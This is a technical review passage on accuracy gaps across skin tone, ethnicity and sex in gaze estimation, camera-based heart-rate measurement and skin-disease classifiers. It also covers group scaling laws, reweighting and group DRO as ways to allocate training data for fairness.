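When the test included wide angles, the range of angles in the training data mattered more than the number of people. On Gaze360, a ResNet-50 trained on GazeCapture's roughly 1,400 people had an error only 2.6° lower than one trained on 15 laptop users. Training on 80 people from ETH-XGaze lowered the error by 8.1° relative to the same 15-person model. On MPIIFaceGaze, where people mostly face the camera, GazeCapture was a better training set than ETH-XGaze. The datasets also differ in lighting and image quality, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect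 of the number of people or the range of angles.

UniGaze-H is trained in two stages. In the first, the network learns to fill in missing parts of about 1.66 million normalised face images, with 75% of each image hidden and no gaze labels. In the second, it learns to estimate gaze from labelled images. About 65% of the first-stage images are real and come from three collections of photographs and video. The rest are synthetic, but they account for 88% of the roughly 265,000 identities in the first-stage data.

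UniGaze-H is also a much larger network than the ResNet-50, so a fairer comparison is with the same architecture pre-trained only on ImageNet, a collection of general photographs. After training on ETH-XGaze, that network had an error of 20.38° on Gaze360, so the face images reduced the error by 45%. But when UniGaze-H was trained on MPIIFaceGaze's gaze labels, its error on ETH-XGaze was 33.11°, compared with 28.25° for the same architecture without the face images. The unlabelled faces did not make up for the lack of gaze labels at wide angles.

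Qin and colleagues also varied the first stage of a smaller version, UniGaze-B. They trained each variant on all but one of the labelled datasets and tested it on the remaining one.

| First-stage images | Error on ETH-XGaze | Error on Gaze360 | Error on MPIIFaceGaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, head within 10° of the camera | 16.70° | 13.78° | 5.29° |
| Real, not normalised | 14.56° | 14.48° | 4.95° |
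| Real | 11.95° | 12.71° | 4.86° |
| Real and synthetic | 11.78° | 12.41° | 4.73° |

Normalisation and a wide range of head poses both helped mainly with wide angles, although the set with a restricted range of poses also had only about a fifth as many images. The synthetic images added little, even though they supplied most of the identities.

### Results since UniGaze

Another way to use unlabelled faces is to train one model on labels produced by another. In *OMNIGAZE*, Qu, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a model on labelled gaze data and used it to estimate gaze in 1.4 million other face images. A second model scored these estimates for reliability, and a third learned from the labelled images and the more reliable estimates. Training only on the labelled images from Gaze360 and ETH-XGaze gave an error of 6.17° on MPIIFaceGaze. Adding all the estimates reduced it to 4.97°, and selecting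 and weighting them by reliability reduced it to 3.44°. A larger version reached 3.03°, lower than any UniGaze result in the table for MPIIFaceGaze. Li and Soleymani left OmniGaze out of their comparison because they could not obtain the trained model and thought its test splits were underspecified.

Li and Soleymani's FlexGaze (November 2026) labels gaze direction as the line from a person's head to the spot they are estimated to be looking at. One existing program estimates that spot in a photograph, and another estimates how far away everything is. This produced labels for 3.24 million heads, including many turned away from the camera. On a dataset with measured gaze, the labels were wrong by 15.93° on average, compared with 37.68° for a constant prediction. A model trained only on these labels was useful for wide angles, with an error of 12.47° on Gaze360, but it did worse than a constant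 prediction on GazeCapture.

Li and Soleymani then trained it further on the same five labelled datasets as UniGaze-H. It beat UniGaze-H on six of eight test sets with about a seventh as many parameters. When a whole dataset with wide angles was missing from the labelled data, UniGaze-H's published errors were still lower, at 11.29° against 16.98° on ETH-XGaze and 12.37° against 17.74° on Gaze360.

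These comparisons are rough because the groups prepare their test images differently. Li and Soleymani measured an error of 16.12° on Gaze360 for the released UniGaze-H, while Qin and colleagues reported 9.07° after training on the same five datasets. The choice and cropping of test images can evidently matter as much as the choice of model.

More labelled data can also make a model worse at some angles. With ETH-XGaze left out, the further training reduced FlexGaze's error by 5.3° for people looking within 30° of the camera but raised it by 6.5° for everybody else. Similarly, UniGaze-H's error on Gaze360 was 11.19° after training on ETH-XGaze alone but 12.37° after training on four datasets, perhaps because the additional images mostly showed people facing the camera.

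The pre-training images vary in people, lighting and cameras at once, so the gains do not show which kind of variety helped most. A large collection can also have a narrow range of skin tones. UniGaze and OmniGaze both used VGGFace2, which consists largely of light-skinned faces.

### Errors by ethnicity and sex

Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, compared the errors of five published gaze models between groups. The Gaze360 and GazeCapture datasets had no labels for ethnicity or sex, so the researchers used a model trained on the FairFace dataset to guess both from the face. A person then corrected obvious mistakes and marked doubtful cases as unsure. The table uses "white" and "Black" for the groups that Akgül and colleagues call Caucasian and Afro-American.

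| Dataset | White | Asian | Black | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze360 | 118,650 (60%) | 64,041 (32%) | 12,950 (7%) | 1,947 (1%) |
| GazeCapture | 1,827,875 (75%) | 241,127 (10%) | 178,250 (7%) | 198,252 (8%) |

These counts are of images, not people. If Gaze360's images were spread evenly over its 238 subjects, only about 16 subjects would be Black. The analysis excluded more GazeCapture images as unsure than it counted as Black, so classifying the unsure images differently could noticeably change the results for Black subjects.

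All five models learned from Gaze360. The next table gives their average errors on its test images and on GazeCapture.

| Model | Gaze360: white | Asian | Black | GazeCapture: white | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossGaze | 9.8° | 10.2° | 10.7° | 16.8° | 17.6° | 21.2° |
| MCGaze | 10.3° | 11.3° | 11.7° | 40.8° | 41.8° | 37.7° |
| L2CS-Net | 10.4° | 11.0° | 11.8° | 18.1° | 17.5° | 19.7° |
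| PureGaze | 10.7° | 11.1° | 12.3° | 16.4° | 16.4° | 18.6° |
| GazeTR | 10.2° | 11.4° | 11.7° | 19.5° | 16.6° | 20.0° |

On Gaze360, every model was most accurate for white people and least accurate for Black people, with a gap in error of 0.8° to 1.5°. At a viewing distance of 600 mm, 1.5° is about 16 mm on a screen. Errors were 0.2° to 0.8° larger for men than for women.

On GazeCapture, the group with the largest errors varied by model. Four models still had their largest errors on Black people, but MCGaze had its smallest errors on them, and L2CS-Net and GazeTR did better on Asian people than on white people. These results deserve less weight because all the errors are more than twice the 7.78° that Li and Soleymani measured for always predicting the same direction, and Qin and colleagues' ResNet-50 had an error of only 9.90° after training on the same dataset. GazeCapture records points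 on a screen, which Akgül and colleagues had to convert into directions, so part of the error may come from the conversion or from mismatched camera geometry.

Akgül and colleagues tested the differences for statistical significance as if each frame were independent. Frames of the same person are not, so these tests make the results look more certain than they are. On GazeCapture, for example, PureGaze's difference of 0.3° between men and women counts as highly significant. A test that treated each person, rather than each frame, as one observation might well find that some of the differences could be due to chance.

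They also retrained the models in three ways that give smaller groups more influence. Oversampling duplicates images from the smaller groups until all groups are the same size. Resampling draws each image with a probability inversely proportional to the size of its group. Loss reweighting multiplies each image's error by a similar factor during training. With Gaze360's overall proportions, an image of a Black person would count about nine times as much as one of a white person. The table shows the effect on the gap between Black and white people on Gaze360.

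| Model | Original gap | Oversampling | Resampling | Loss reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossGaze | 0.8° | 1.5° | 1.2° | 0.7° |
| MCGaze | 1.5° | 2.1° | 1.3° | −1.6° |
| L2CS-Net | 1.4° | 1.2° | 1.1° | 0.9° |
| PureGaze | 1.5° | 1.1° | 0.7° | 1.2° |
| GazeTR | 1.5° | 1.4° | 1.4° | 1.7° |

Resampling with PureGaze gave the best single result, but more than a third of that improvement came from a larger error on white people. After loss reweighting, MCGaze had a negative gap, meaning it did better on Black people than on white people, but only because its errors rose to 16.8° and 18.5° respectively. Akgül and colleagues made 160 comparisons for each method, using four overlapping measures of fairness on both datasets. Resampling and loss reweighting each improved fairness in 77 of them, and oversampling in 68.

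The limited effect is not surprising, because all three methods reuse the same images and so add no new faces, rooms or camera positions. Akgül and colleagues suggest that low contrast may also hide details of the eyes in some groups. If so, extra weight would mainly teach the model noise. Alternatively, the groups may have been recorded in different surroundings.

Camera geometry could be confounded with ethnicity in the same way. Gaze errors depend strongly on head angle, and the comparison didn't match the groups for head angle or distance. If Gaze360's Black subjects stood further from the camera or turned their heads more, they would have larger errors even if the models handled every group equally well. Comparing images with similar angles, distances and lighting would help separate these explanations, though with so few Black subjects the answer would still be uncertain.

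## Reading pulse and skin disease from images

Some medical programs depend on skin colour. One kind estimates heart rate from tiny colour changes in a video of the face, and another identifies skin diseases in photographs. People with dark skin are scarce in the training data for both kinds of program. Heart-rate estimation also has the physical problem mentioned earlier, that a camera receives a weaker pulse signal from dark skin.

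### How a camera reads a pulse

Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the small vessels of the face. Blood absorbs light, so the skin darkens slightly, then lightens again before the next beat. The change is too small to see, but a camera can record it. Researchers call this way of measuring the pulse remote photoplethysmography, or rPPG. *Diverse R-PPG* (Chari, Kabra and colleagues, 2020) breaks it into four steps.

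1. Find the face in each frame and cut out the eyes and mouth, which carry no useful pulse.
2. Average the remaining pixels, so that each frame gives one red, one green and one blue value.
3. Combine the three colours into a single wave. Head movements tend to brighten or darken all three together, while blood changes them by different amounts, so a suitable combination cancels much of the movement.
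4. Find the strongest frequency in the wave between 0.7 and 3.5 cycles per second. A peak at 1.2 cycles per second means 72 beats per minute (bpm).

A neural network can replace some or all of these steps. It learns from videos of people who wore a medical sensor during filming.

### What melanin does to the signal

Melanin lies mostly in the epidermis, the outer layer of skin, while the blood is in the dermis below. In Chari and colleagues' model, light passes through the epidermis, reflects off the dermis and passes through the epidermis again. The skin's reflectance is therefore

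$$R = T^2 R_d$$

where $T$ is the fraction of light that gets through the epidermis and $R_d$ is the reflectance of the dermis. If a heartbeat changes $R_d$ by $\Delta R_d$, the relative change in the light reaching the camera is

$$\frac{\Delta R}{R} = \frac{T^2 \Delta R_d}{T^2 R_d} = \frac{\Delta R_d}{R_d}$$

Melanin affects only $T$, which cancels out, so a heartbeat changes the light from dark and pale skin by the same percentage. But dark skin returns less light, so the same percentage change amounts to fewer photons, and the camera's noise does not shrink as fast as the signal.

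In the earlier example, a lighter face sends 10,000 photons to a pixel and a darker one sends 2,000, with noise of 100 and 45. If a heartbeat changes the light by 0.5%, the signal is 50 photons on the lighter face, or half the noise, and 10 photons on the darker face, or about a fifth of the noise. Averaging 10,000 pixels reduces the noise a hundredfold, so the signal becomes 50 times the noise on the lighter face and 22 times on the darker one. The darker face needs five times as much light, or five times as many pixels, to reach the same ratio.

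Both signals would be clear enough if photon noise were the only problem, but real videos also contain movement, and compression can discard changes this small. Shine from the skin's surface carries no pulse, and it makes up a larger share of the light from a dark face. The equation above leaves out shine, so it somewhat overestimates how clear the pulse is on dark skin.

If the model is roughly right, brighter light and better exposure could recover much of the lost signal, but only during filming. Results from sensors that touch the skin and supply their own light are mixed. *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG From Methods to Clinical Translation* (2026), a review, cites several studies that found larger heart-rate errors on darker skin and one that found no significant effect across six commercial wearables. Heart rate depends only on the timing of the beats. Blood-pressure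 estimates also use the height and shape of the wave, so a weak signal may harm them more.

### Who is in the pulse datasets

*Overcoming Difficulty in Obtaining Dark-Skinned Subjects for Remote-PPG by Synthetic Augmentation* (Ba, Wang and colleagues, 2021) puts the share of dark-skinned subjects at roughly 10% in the MMSE-HR dataset, 5% in UBFC-rPPG and zero in AFRL. UBFC-rPPG has 42 subjects, so 5% is about two people.

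Dark-skinned people are still scarce in public datasets. The five used in *SAMA* (November 2026), a paper on a heart-rate method, had almost none, and only two participants had skin-type labels. Estimating skin tone from the videos did not help. The individual typology angle, a measure of skin tone, ranged from −90° to 94°. Because the videos were dim, one dataset of light-skinned people had a median of −46°, which would normally indicate dark skin.

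Poor performance on dark skin can also lead researchers to exclude dark-skinned people. *Validity and Reliability of the Heart Rate Matching Task*, a study of how well people sense their own heartbeat, admitted only white participants to its online experiment because the experiment relied on rPPG. Such narrow samples can produce impressive results. In *Facial video photoplethysmography for measuring average and quasi-instantaneous heart rate*, 99.8% of ten-second readings were within 1 bpm, but the participants were mostly young and white, and all sat still.

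### Errors by skin type

In *PhysFlow*, Comas, Alomar and colleagues (2024) trained three networks on the UCLA-rPPG dataset and tested them on MMPD. They left out videos with exercise or unusual lighting. The table gives the mean absolute error in bpm by Fitzpatrick type. POS and CHROM are fixed formulas that need no training. The last two columns show the networks' errors after Comas and colleagues added artificially darkened videos to the training data.

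| Method | III | IV | V | VI | V, with darkened videos | VI, with darkened videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS | 5.8 | 9.1 | 12.8 | 11.2 | – | – |
| CHROM | 6.6 | 10.6 | 14.7 | 12.5 | – | – |
| PhysNet | 3.9 | 7.7 | 10.7 | 13.7 | 7.4 | 9.5 |
| EfficientPhys | 4.2 | 7.4 | 11.9 | 16.3 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| DPMN+TDM | 3.1 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 11.1 | 6.8 | 8.7 |

The formulas' errors roughly doubled between type III and type VI, probably because the signal was weaker. The formulas have no training set that could be unbalanced, though their designers may have tuned them on mostly light-skinned people. Without the darkened videos, the networks' errors rose by a factor of 3.5 to 3.9, which suggests that their training data added to the problem. On type VI, POS did better than two of the three networks, and PhysNet's estimates had almost no correlation with the true heart rates.

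Comas and colleagues also cite a 2020 meta-analysis of three datasets, in which Nowara and colleagues found a significantly poorer signal for skin type VI than for the other types.

### Better algorithms and radar

Relying more on the parts of the face where the pulse is clearest can improve a weak signal. *DistancePPG* (2015) reports that this raised the signal-to-noise ratio by 4.1 decibels on average and by 6 to 7 decibels on darker skin. However, the study had only 12 subjects, four of whom had brown or dark skin.

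Chari and colleagues tested a similar weighting on VITAL, a dataset they made with 54 people, two phones and several kinds of lighting. The weighting slightly reduced the error for light-skinned people, from 3.94 to 3.86 bpm, but raised it for dark-skinned people from 6.20 to 7.24 bpm. When the signal is weak, such a method may treat noise as a clear pulse and give the wrong regions more weight. Chari and colleagues' own method, designed to account for camera noise and shine, reduced the errors to 3.74 and 5.65 bpm, a modest gain that left most of the gap between the two groups.

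Radar avoids the problem by detecting the small chest movements that the heartbeat causes, which do not depend on skin colour. *Contrast-Phys+* (Sun and Li, 2023) compares radar with cameras on the EquiPleth dataset. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in bpm, which give large mistakes extra weight.

| Sensor and method | Overall error | Gap between dark and light skin |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, PhysNet | 5.26 | 4.05 |
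| Camera, Contrast-Phys+ | 4.40 | 1.96 |
| Radar | 6.12 | 0.85 |
| Camera and radar | 3.42 | 1.44 |

Radar alone had the smallest gap but the largest overall error. Combining it with a camera gave the lowest error and still a fairly small gap. The radar results come from an earlier study by Vilesov and colleagues, so the test conditions may have differed. The combination also needs a radar unit, so it wouldn't work for an app that has to run on any phone.

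Contrast-Phys+ had a gap less than half the size of PhysNet's, without any extra sensor. It is trained to produce matching rhythms from different patches of skin, since every part of a face has the same pulse rate. At least part of PhysNet's gap therefore came from the network and its training rather than the camera's limits.

### Darkening videos of light-skinned people

Recruiting dark-skinned subjects and recording them with medical sensors takes time, so some researchers alter existing videos instead. Ba and colleagues started with a network that makes a white person's face look African. It works on one frame at a time, so it changes the skin colour but loses the pulse. They then trained a second network to produce colours similar to the first network's while keeping the original pulse readable. A third network learned to estimate the pulse from both the original and the darkened videos.

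The training videos came from 32 people in UBFC-rPPG, and the test videos from 58 people in VITAL. The table gives mean absolute errors in beats per minute for Ba and colleagues' network (PRN) and an existing one (3D-CNN).

| Network | Training videos | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-CNN | Real | 3.31 | 5.86 | 7.19 |
| 3D-CNN | Real and darkened | 2.32 | 3.18 | 5.89 |
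| PRN | Real | 3.38 | 4.67 | 6.92 |
| PRN | Darkened | 4.36 | 4.52 | 5.61 |
| PRN | Real and darkened | 2.37 | 2.95 | 4.97 |

Ba and colleagues report a 31% lower error for dark-skinned people, but this compares PRN with the darkened videos (4.97) to a different network, 3D-CNN, without them (7.19). Within each network, the darkened videos reduced error for dark-skinned people by 28% with PRN and 18% with 3D-CNN. For light-skinned people, they reduced it by 30% with both networks. Errors on dark skin remained at least twice as large as those on light skin.

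The PRN trained only on darkened videos is better evidence that training on such videos helps specifically with dark skin. Its error was lower than that of the PRN trained on real videos for skin types V and VI, but higher for types I and II. Only 12 test subjects had type V or VI skin, though, so a few people could have changed the result.

PhysFlow, Comas and colleagues' method, describes the target skin by lightness and hue, so it can produce a continuous range of tones. It does not need a separate network to change a face's apparent race, but its training set must include some dark-skinned people. It reduced the error on type VI by 21% to 35%, depending on the network, and all three networks then beat POS. Their errors on type VI were still more than twice those the same networks made on type III when trained without the darkened videos.

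Both methods copy the pulse from a light-skinned person, and both reward the generator for keeping it readable. A realistic imitation of dark skin would shrink the pulse in proportion to the rest of the light, add the noise of a darker image and leave the surface shine at full strength. Neither method's training goals require this, so the darkened videos reproduce the colour of dark skin much better than the physics. A network trained on them can learn to find a clear pulse in dark pixels, but it gets little practice with a pulse almost lost in noise. This may be one reason why large gaps remained.

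Computer-generated people offer more control because a program can simulate how blood changes the light from the skin. According to Ba and colleagues, one such system took about 20 seconds to render each frame, while their own generator took 0.005 seconds. Dark-skinned avatars were also scarce.

### A larger and more diverse collection

Combining existing datasets can reduce error on dark skin. *A Skin-Tone-Aware Dual-Representation Remote Photoplethysmography Framework for Contactless Respiratory Rate Estimation* (2026) estimates breathing rate from video. The model's error on the darkest skin type was 2.91 breaths per minute after training on combined datasets, lower than after training on any one of them.

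Google made a much larger collection for a system that measures heart rate when somebody unlocks their phone. In *Passive heart-rate monitoring during smartphone use in everyday life*, Liao, Di Achille and colleagues (2026) developed the system with 192,353 videos from 485 people and tested it on 162,546 videos from 211 others. They deliberately over-represented people with the darkest skin, according to an earlier version of the paper (Liao, Di Achille and colleagues, 2025). This group made up 22% of the training subjects in the laboratory and 38% of those who recorded themselves in daily life.

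The system gives each eight-second video a confidence score and discards readings with low scores. The table shows results from daily life. Errors are averages, expressed as a percentage of the true heart rate, and the last column comes from the 2025 version.

| Monk tones | Error | Videos that gave a valid reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 5.04% | 58% |
| 5–7 | 5.12% | 45% |
| 8–10 | 7.84% | 25% |

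At a heart rate of 70 bpm, these errors are about 3.5, 3.6 and 5.5 bpm. *Towards passive heart health monitoring via smartphone camera* (Teasley and Poh, 2026) reports that each of 15 leading rival models had an error above 10% for at least one group, while Google's system was below 10% for all three. Some of its advantage may come from training on videos recorded the same way as the test videos.

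Liao and colleagues call the system equitable because it met their preset target that no group's error be more than five percentage points worse than the others'. That margin is generous because the typical error is about 5%, so one group's error could be nearly twice another's and still meet the target. The darkest group's error was still 2.75 points higher than everyone else's (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.70).

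The share of valid readings differed more between groups than the errors did. Subjects recorded about 231 videos a day on average. At that rate, a person in the lightest group would get 134 valid readings and a person in the darkest group 58. Even 58 is often enough to estimate a daily resting heart rate, which needs at least 20 valid readings, but a person in the darkest group who wants a single reading now would often have to try several times. The error figures cover only videos that passed the confidence check, which removed three quarters of the darkest group's videos.

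Teasley and Poh attribute the missing readings to the difficulty of detecting the pulse in darker skin, and suggest adjusting the camera's exposure or recording more often. The study doesn't show how much the diverse training data helped, because Google did not report training the same system on a less diverse set of the same size. Google has released a large dataset for non-commercial research, so other researchers may be able to run that comparison.

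### Skin disease on dark skin

A program that recognises skin disease usually works from a still photograph, often a close-up in good light. The camera can then record most of the visible detail on any skin, so the main shortage is of training examples. Inflammation that looks pink or red on pale skin can look purple, brown or grey on dark skin. A network trained on images of a disease only on pale skin can't learn this difference. Adding photographs of more skin tones can help it do so, but won't restore faint redness that an under-exposed photograph failed to record.

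In 2022, Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues published the best-known test of this problem, using a dataset called Diverse Dermatology Images. It contains 656 photographs of 570 patients from Stanford's clinics, with diagnoses confirmed by examining tissue under a microscope. The researchers matched patients with the lightest skin types to patients with the darkest by age, sex and kind of diagnosis, so that differences in disease would not be mistaken for an effect of skin tone.

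Three programs that separate malignant from benign skin growths had scored about 0.9 on their original tests. The score is the probability that a program rates a random malignant case higher than a random benign one, so guessing scores 0.5. On a new set of images, the programs scored between 0.56 and 0.67 overall, with 0.61 to 0.72 on the lightest skin and 0.50 to 0.57 on the darkest. Most of the drop therefore also affected light-skinned patients, probably because the new dataset included uncommon diseases and came from a different hospital.

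Fine-tuning the programs, or training them further, on some of the diverse images closed the performance gap between light and dark skin. This is good evidence that the programs had lacked such examples, but the training and test images came from the same clinics, so the result might not hold elsewhere. Dermatologists also did worse on the images of dark skin. Many training sets use dermatologists' visual judgements as labels, so adding photographs of dark skin will help less if more of those labels are wrong.

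Researchers have also tried recolouring existing images. Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting*, describe one method that makes 180 colour variations of each picture and another that shifts its lightness and yellowness towards a chosen skin type. They object that nothing guarantees the new colours are appropriate. Recolouring can also change the skin around a rash without reproducing how the rash would look on dark skin, a weakness similar to that of the darkened pulse videos.

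### Reweighting by individual skin tone

Paxton and colleagues give more weight in training to existing images with unusual skin tones, without sorting people into types. Their method measures the individual typology angle at every skin pixel and compares each image's distribution of angles with the typical distribution in the training set. An image gets a weight near 1 if few others differ from the typical distribution by the same amount, and a weight near 0 if many do.

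The method was tested on HAM10000, a collection of close-ups of moles and other growths. About 80% of the 1,980 test images were in the lightest of six skin-tone classes. The second-darkest class had 12 images and the darkest had 4. Conventional reweighting by class raised one network's accuracy on the darkest class from 25% to 75% and lowered another's from 50% to 25%. With only four images, that means two more correct answers for the first network and one fewer for the second.

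The new method had mixed results. Paxton and colleagues measured the correlation between how common a skin tone was in the training data and how accurate the network was on it, so a value near zero is better. With the measure of difference they recommend, the correlation moved from 0.38 to −0.18 for one network and from −0.36 to 0.08 for a second, but hardly changed for the third. Some other measures made the correlation worse. The weights also don't depend on the direction of a difference, so an unusually pale image can get as much extra weight as an unusually dark one.

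Part of the variation may come from colour casts in the images rather than skin tone. Within the lightest class, one network's estimated accuracy fell by about 20% as the angle rose from 60° to 120°. An angle above 90° requires a negative b*, which means the skin looks bluish. Healthy skin is normally yellowish, so these images probably have a colour cast from the camera or later editing. Paxton and colleagues acknowledge that the makers of HAM10000 adjusted the brightness and hue of its images. Giving such images extra weight may teach a network to handle unusual colour casts, but it cannot teach the network how diseases look on dark skin if the collection has hardly any examples.

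## How much data each group needs

Giving extra weight to a few images is an easy substitute for collecting more. To judge whether it is enough, a developer has to know how fast a group's error falls as its allocation, or share of the training set, grows. Rolf and colleagues propose a formula for this. They treat the allocation as a choice developers make, like the choice of network, and look for the allocation that gives the lowest error.

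### The group scaling law

A scaling law predicts a model's error from the amount of training data. Rolf and colleagues' version predicts the error on each group $g$:

$$E_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training samples from the group, and $n$ is the number from all groups together.

- The first term is error that only the group's own data can reduce. A network can't learn how a rash looks on dark skin from pictures of pale skin.
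- The second term is error that anybody's data can reduce. Every photograph of a mole helps a network learn to find a mole's edge.
- The last term, $\delta_g$, is error that more data cannot remove. It may come from wrong labels, or from images that lack the necessary information, such as a face the camera recorded as solid black.

The exponents $p$ and $q$ set how quickly the first two terms shrink. If $p$ is 0.5, halving the first term takes four times as much data from the group.

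If a developer trains a separate model for each group, other groups' data is no help and $\tau_g$ is zero. If group membership makes no difference to the task, $\sigma_g$ is zero and every allocation works equally well. Most tasks fall between these extremes. Rolf and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which the same features predict the answer for everybody, but one group's answers are all higher by a constant. The model learns the effect of the features from everyone's data, but it can learn each group's constant only from that group's data.

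The law assumes that samples are independent, but images of the same person are not. Five hundred images of ten people are much less useful than one image each of 500 people. For data from people, the number of subjects may therefore be a better value for $n_g$ than the number of images.

### The best share for a small group

Suppose that a training set has 10,000 samples, 500 from group A and 9,500 from group B. Both groups have $p = q = 0.5$, $\sigma^2 = 2$, $\tau^2 = 1$ and $\delta = 0.02$. The predicted errors are

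$$E_A = \frac{2}{\sqrt{500}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} + 0.02 = 0.089 + 0.010 + 0.020 = 11.9\%$$

$$E_B = \frac{2}{\sqrt{9{,}500}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} + 0.02 = 0.021 + 0.010 + 0.020 = 5.1\%$$

The two groups are equally hard to learn, so the whole gap comes from the allocation. The table shows the effect of changing A's share while keeping the total at 10,000. The last column assumes A makes up 5% of users.

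| A's share of the training set | Error on A | Error on B | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 5.40% |
| 12.3% | 8.7% | 5.1% | 5.31% |
| 25% | 7.0% | 5.3% | 5.39% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.83% |

The average error across users is lowest when about 12% of the training samples come from A, more than twice A's share of users. Starting from 500 samples from A and 9,500 from B, adding one sample from A lowers A's error about 83 times as much as adding one from B lowers B's. B has only 19 times as many users as A, so replacing a sample from B with one from A lowers the average error.

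To find the best share, write $\alpha_g$ for a group's allocation and $\gamma_g$ for its share of users. Only the first term of the law depends on the allocation, so the developer needs to minimise the sum of $\gamma_g \sigma_g^2 \alpha_g^{-p}$ over the groups. At the minimum, moving a sliver of data from one group to another makes no difference, so $\gamma_g \sigma_g^2 \alpha_g^{-(p+1)}$ must be the same for every group. Since the allocations add up to 1,

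$$\alpha_g^* = \frac{(\gamma_g \sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h (\gamma_h \sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}}$$

In the example, $\sigma^2$ is the same for both groups, so it cancels. The exponent is 2/3, so A's best share is $0.05^{2/3} / (0.05^{2/3} + 0.95^{2/3}) = 0.136/1.102 = 12.3\%$. This share doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, $\tau$ or $\delta$. If A were harder to learn, with a $\sigma^2$ of 4, its best share would rise to 18%.

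Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that if groups differ only in size, the allocation of training data with the lowest average error gives every group of below-average size at least as large a share of the data as its share of the population. Even a developer who cares only about average error therefore has a reason to over-represent small groups.

A developer may instead want to minimize the largest group error. In the example, this requires equal shares, which lower A's error to 5.8% and raise the average error by about half a percentage point compared with the best share. A share of 25% is a reasonable compromise, since it gives the same average error as the original 5% share but a much lower error on A.

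Minimising the largest error can be a bad goal when the gap has a physical cause. Suppose A's $\delta$ is 0.10, perhaps because the camera receives a weak signal from these people, and everything else stays the same. With equal shares of the training data, the errors are 13.8% for A and 5.8% for B. Giving A 96% of the data minimises the largest error, and both groups then have an error of 13.0%. A's error falls by less than one percentage point, while B's rises by more than seven.

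### Reweighting existing images

When developers can't collect more data, they can change how much each sample counts in training. Importance weighting multiplies a sample's error by $\gamma_g / \alpha_g$, its group's share of users divided by the group's share of the training set. If A made up half of users but only 5% of the training set, each sample from A would have a weight of 10 and each sample from B a weight of 0.53. Akgül and colleagues reweighted the loss for gaze models in a similar way, which improved fairness in about half of their comparisons.

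The weighted training error is an unbiased estimate of the error over users, but it's a noisy one. The 500 samples from A are still the same 500 samples, and anything unusual about them now counts ten times as much. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, show that for a certain class of models the resulting error grows with

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{n_A} + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{n_B}$$

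where $\lambda$ is the total weight on group A. With 500 and 9,500 samples and half the weight on each group, this comes to 0.00053, the same as for an unweighted set of only 1,900 samples. Collecting 5,000 from each group would give 0.0001, as expected of 10,000 samples.

Full importance weighting therefore goes too far unless the dataset is very large. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, work out the best compromise for a linear model in which the two groups' answers differ by a constant $c$:

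$$\lambda^* = \frac{\gamma_A + \eta\,\alpha_A}{1 + \eta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{s^2 (d+1)}{n\, c^2\, \alpha_A (1 - \alpha_A)}$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the noise and $d$ is the number of features. Suppose that A makes up half of users but 5% of the training set, that there are 50 features, and that $s$ and $c$ are equal. With 1,000 samples, the best total weight on A is 27%. With 10,000 samples, it is 46%, close to the 50% that full importance weighting would give A.

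Neither formula covers the training of a whole deep network, where importance weights can have almost no effect. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with weights that favoured one animal by up to 256 to 1. The weights changed the network's answers early in training, but the effect faded over 1,000 passes through the data. A large network can eventually classify every training image correctly, so it no longer has to accept errors on one group to reduce errors on another. Removing images of one animal also changed the network's answers, and weighting the remaining images to compensate did not reverse this.

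Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the largest group error in the training set instead of the average:

$$\min_f \max_g \hat{E}_g(f)$$

where $\hat{E}_g(f)$ is model $f$'s average training error on group $g$. In effect, it keeps moving weight to whichever group has the highest error. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on CelebA, where a network had to tell blond hair from dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men, so a network could do well on average by treating a male face as evidence of dark hair. The table gives accuracy on new images, first on average and then for the worst of the four combinations of sex and hair colour.

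| Training | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until the network fits the training images | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| With a strong penalty on large parameters | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Stopped early | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

Group DRO made no difference when the network fitted the training images perfectly, because every group's training error was close to zero. It helped greatly when a penalty or early stopping prevented a perfect fit. A smaller network can have a similar effect. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports a worst-group error of 25.6% on CelebA for reweighted models too small to fit all the training data.

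The CelebA result is also a favourable case for reweighting. The training set had many images of men and many of blond hair, and the network mainly had to stop relying on a misleading clue. The rare group was fairly large, with 1,387 examples.

In a related result, Rolf and colleagues prove that unless the weights already suit how much errors vary within each group, a different combination of weights and allocation estimates the same error with less noise. If a group's weight is too high, the better combination has a lower weight and more samples for that group.

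### Experiments on allocation

Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on five datasets, two of which contain images. CIFAR-4 has small pictures of birds, horses, cars and planes, and the task is to classify each subject as moving through the air or on land. Its groups are animals and vehicles. ISIC has photographs of skin growths, which a network classifies as benign or malignant, and its groups are patients aged 55 or over and younger patients. The other three datasets cover book ratings, online courses and incomes. For each dataset, they kept the size of the training set fixed, varied the groups' shares from 0 to 100% and repeated the training ten times.

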